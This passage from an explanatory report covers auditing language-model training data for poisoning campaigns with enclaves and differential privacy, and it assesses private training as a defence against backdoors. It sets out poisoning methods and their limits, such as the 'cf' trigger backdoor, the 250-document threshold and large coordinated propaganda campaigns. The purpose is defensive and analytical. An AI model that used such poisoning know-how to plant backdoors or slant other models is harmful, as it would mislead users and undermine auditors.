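| Storage limitation | The working copy disappears when the enclave shuts down | Justify keeping the original dataset |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Data stay encrypted in memory during the search | Protect the original and install security fixes |
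| Accountability | A signed record shows which program ran, and on which dataset | Record why the search was necessary and what the risks were |

An automatic shutdown would have erased the test database that Digi forgot to delete. But an enclave can't help with storage limitation for the original data. If the developer has already deleted the 2024 crawl, there is nothing to search.

Enclaves could also make it harder for an auditor to justify direct access, because a developer could argue that an enclave search is a less intrusive alternative. The auditor would then have to show that the enclave search is inadequate, for instance because it missed 43% of the labelled documents in a trial.

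## What can differential privacy reveal about a poisoned dataset, and what does it hide?

Differential privacy can reveal roughly how many accounts took part in a poisoning campaign, but it hides what any one of them did. It is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of a computation, and developers usually enforce it by adding random noise. An auditor can therefore detect a campaign that used 250 accounts, but a poisoner who wrote everything from one account may be hidden as well as any innocent user.

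A developer can add noise to the totals an auditor receives, for example from a search in an enclave, or add it while training the model. Noise added during training limits what the model learns from each document and may weaken a poisoning attack.

### What epsilon means

Let *D* be a dataset, *D′* the same dataset without one record, and *M* a computation that involves some randomness. *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

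$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same is true with *D* and *D′* swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including a record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times, which is hardly a limit at all. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, and is zero in the counting examples below.

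Nobody can weaken the protection just by processing the published result further, as Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) explain in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*. The developer has to decide what counts as one record, and for an audit this choice can matter more than ε.

### Counting suspicious documents

Suppose a search finds 250 documents containing a campaign's phrases, and the developer adds Laplace noise to the count before releasing it. Laplace noise is a random number that is usually close to zero and is as likely to be negative as positive. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is

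$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where Δ is the most that one protected record can change the count.

If the developer protects each document, Δ is 1. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the released count will be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, so the auditor can easily see that there are about 250 suspicious documents.

Protecting each document doesn't protect a person who wrote many of them. To protect each account when one may have written all 250 documents, the developer has to raise Δ to 250, which raises the noise's standard deviation to about 354. A dataset with no suspicious documents would then produce a noisy count of 250 or more 18% of the time.

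The noise depends on the maximum number of documents an account could have written, so the count is just as useless if 250 accounts wrote one document each. The developer can solve this by counting at most one document per account. The noise's standard deviation then falls back to 1.4, and the 250 accounts can be detected again. But a single account that wrote all 250 documents now adds only 1 to the count, which is too little to distinguish from the noise.

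| What the developer protects (ε = 1) | Standard deviation | One account wrote all 250 | 250 accounts wrote one each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document | 1.4 | Visible | Visible |
| Each account, counting up to 250 documents | 354 | Lost in the noise | Lost in the noise |
| Each account, counting one document | 1.4 | Lost in the noise | Visible |

Differential privacy hides each person's contribution, including a lone poisoner's, but auditors can still count the participants in a coordinated campaign. A lone poisoner can plant a backdoor, because 250 documents can be enough whether they come from one account or many.

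Real campaigns may fall between these extremes. In the Crimea example, 12 accounts posted 280 of the 300 nearly identical comments. If the developer counts only one comment per account, the total before noise is at most 32, which might be a few readers quoting a slogan. If it counts up to 25 per account, and no account posted more than that, the total before noise is 300 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 35, so the auditor could see the campaign clearly. But the developer should choose the limit before looking at the data, because a limit chosen to fit the suspects' behaviour could reveal something about them.

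The developer also needs to know which documents belong to which account. It can't apply a limit per account if it has deleted the user names, or if its crawler saved each web page and its comments as a single document. A text can also concern several people. *It's My Data Too* (2025) gives the example of an email, which may contain private information about the recipients as well as the sender. The paper proposes linking each text to everyone it concerns. Without those links, a count that protects the people who wrote the campaign's articles might not protect the Ukrainian official they falsely accuse.

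### Repeated questions

If an auditor asks for the same count 100 times and gets fresh noise each time, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Fu and colleagues warn that people can combine noisy results this way to reconstruct sensitive information. The developer therefore has to set a privacy budget, a total ε for all the answers, and each question uses part of it.

Suppose the total privacy budget is ε = 1 and the auditor expects to run 20 searches. If the developer divides the budget equally, each search gets ε = 0.05, and the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1.4 to 28. The auditor can still easily detect a count of 250 accounts, but not a count of 12. Weekly counts are an exception if the developer protects each document. Because each document belongs to only one week, releasing a year of weekly counts uses no more of the budget than releasing a single count.

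A privacy budget suits an audit with a fixed list of questions. If the budget covers twenty searches and the auditor then learns that the campaign misspells the name of a Crimean town, the developer has to refuse a search for the misspelling or accept weaker privacy than it promised.

### Why noisy scores are worse than noisy counts

An auditor who wants to find the documents behind an answer needs a score for each one, and noise damages these scores much more than a large count. *ScoreShield* (2026) tested this with the scores a model used to find documents similar to a question before answering it. In one setting, the model answered 55.5% of the questions correctly with exact scores but only 39.4% with ε = 1, below the 46.4% baseline. Accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55% at ε = 100, where the formal protection is practically meaningless.

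Scores for a document's influence on the model are even harder to protect. Differential privacy requires a result to change little when one record is removed, but an influence score is meant to measure that change. Fu and colleagues add that the usual formulas can greatly magnify the effect of an unusual document. To guarantee privacy, the developer would have to add enough noise for the worst case, which could make the ranking useless. Of the scoring methods they compare, only one formally limits a single record's effect, and it does so by considering only a small neighbourhood of similar examples.

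The paper also describes a more limited arrangement, in which people learn the score of their own record while everyone else's stays protected. A newspaper could use it to find out whether its own pages had influenced a model. It would not help an auditor who wants to know about somebody else's pages.

### Are noisy counts anonymous in the EU?

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation warn that "noisy data may leak information in unexpected ways" and that it is typically hard to tell whether inaccuracies are large enough to stop someone from linking the data to other records.

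Noise helps protect privacy when someone subtracts one total from another. In one of the EDPB's examples, comparing two salary totals reveals a single engineer's salary, and noise in the published total would make that figure less precise.

One of the draft's tests, which is close to the idea behind differential privacy, compares what someone could infer about a person from two versions of the released data, one made with that person's records and one without. If the inference works equally well from both, it doesn't depend on that person's data. A count released with account-level privacy at a small ε should do well on this test, but one with only document-level privacy could do badly, because removing one person might remove 250 documents.

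The developer still has to choose ε and defend the choice. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft guidelines, points out that they do not explain when to use differential privacy rather than another technique. Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 30 October, so the final version may be more specific.

### Private training as a defence against poisoning

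Differentially private training shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, sums the gradients over a large batch, and adds random noise before updating the model's parameters. This limits how much any single example can change the model.

A poisoner with many examples can push further. If δ is zero, changing *k* records can make an outcome up to

$$e^{k\varepsilon}$$

times as likely, a rule known as group privacy. Suppose that training on clean data would produce a model with a certain harmful behaviour once in 1,000 attempts. With 250 poisoned documents and ε = 0.01, the factor is about 12, so the attack could succeed at most 12 times in 1,000. At ε = 1, the factor is a number with 109 digits. The guarantee then permits the attack to succeed every time.

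Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proposed using this limit as a defence. They assumed a powerful attacker who knows all the training data and the training method, but not the random noise. They measured how far the trained model was from the attacker's goal, and proved that reducing this distance by a factor of τ requires changing at least

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ln \tau$$

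records. To get ten times closer, the attacker has to change at least 231 records at ε = 0.01, but possibly only 3 at ε = 1. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, attacks did less damage than the theory allows, though they still worked with enough poisoned records.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that private training reduced the damage from most of the attacks they tried, even when it added too little noise to provide meaningful privacy. Poisoned examples tended to produce larger gradients than clean ones, so limiting gradient size affected them most. The experiments used small models, mostly image classifiers.

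More recently, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They added the meaningless word "cf" to some of the 67,349 training examples and labelled those examples with the answer the attacker wanted.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
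|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | Nearly 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned examples, private training almost eliminated the backdoor, even though the group privacy guarantee is meaningless for that many records at both ε = 1 and ε = 8. With 3,367, it had almost no effect on the backdoor. Private training also reduced the model's accuracy on clean reviews, by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1.

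Waheed and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, a filter called ONION that deletes words that look out of place. It did better against the larger attacks, and kept the attack's success at around 8% however many examples they poisoned. But ONION works because the trigger, "cf", looks odd in a film review. A fluent article about Crimea would contain nothing obvious for it to delete.

Private training probably wouldn't stop that article's slant either, if thousands of similar pages make the same argument. Waheed and colleagues explain that limiting each example's influence doesn't prevent a large group of poisoned examples from pushing the model in a shared direction. Such a limit would do little to stop a state that can publish 200,000 pages.

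### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy, on the same data mixture as its Gemma 2 models. The model's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a whole document or everything by one author. Long documents can be split across sequences, and the training mixture can include the same document up to seven times, with repeated sequences counting as separate records. The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 sequences even without repeats. At ε = 2, the group privacy guarantee for 410 sequences is worthless. VaultGemma's ε is therefore not evidence that the model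 would resist such an attack, though it still might in practice.

Differential privacy also made VaultGemma perform much worse. It correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. The VaultGemma Team judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

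Later tests also found VaultGemma less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. In articles on AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had not been trained on the relevant Wikipedia articles.

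Differential privacy interferes most with learning rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues trained the original, smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated some more often than others. Without differential privacy, the model could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass. This suggests that private training could keep a model from learning a correction that appears on a few websites while still letting it learn a false claim that a campaign has copied onto thousands.

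Ramesh and colleagues also found that privately trained models tend to repeat the same false statements. An auditor who sees a chatbot keep making the same mistake could easily blame a poisoning campaign when the cause is the noise added during private training.

### Tracing an answer after private training

Training with differential privacy weakens the evidence that connects an answer to a single document. The best public evidence of Russian propaganda in a model's training data is Llama's nearly word-for-word continuation of an RT article. The VaultGemma Team gave their privately trained model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and detected no case of it reproducing the next 50, even approximately. An auditor who gave such a model the start of the RT article would probably learn nothing, although the article might still have influenced the model's answers.

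If a model is private at a small ε, removing any one document and retraining would hardly change the probability of any answer. An auditor using influence estimates would therefore find no single document with a measurable effect on the slant. This is less certain at VaultGemma's ε of 2, where the guarantee allows one sequence to make an answer up to 7.4 times as likely.

Researchers have looked for a compromise that would protect most documents but name the influential ones. In *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) study a rule that requires a model to credit any document that significantly affects its output. The rule allows uncredited documents only a small effect, as differential privacy does for every document. If the model never credits anything, the rule becomes ordinary differential privacy.

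Cohen and Zhang show that a model can follow the rule for every word and still break it for the text as a whole. They also show that the number of queries needed to add credits to an existing model without changing what it writes can grow exponentially with the length of the text. They consider only documents that a model looks up while answering, and leave credit for training data to future work.

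An auditor can still measure the effect of a group of documents. Removing all 280 comments by the 12 accounts could change the model noticeably, even if removing any one comment would not. The auditor has to find the comments first, but private training doesn't prevent that, because it adds noise to the model and leaves the developer's copy of the text unchanged.
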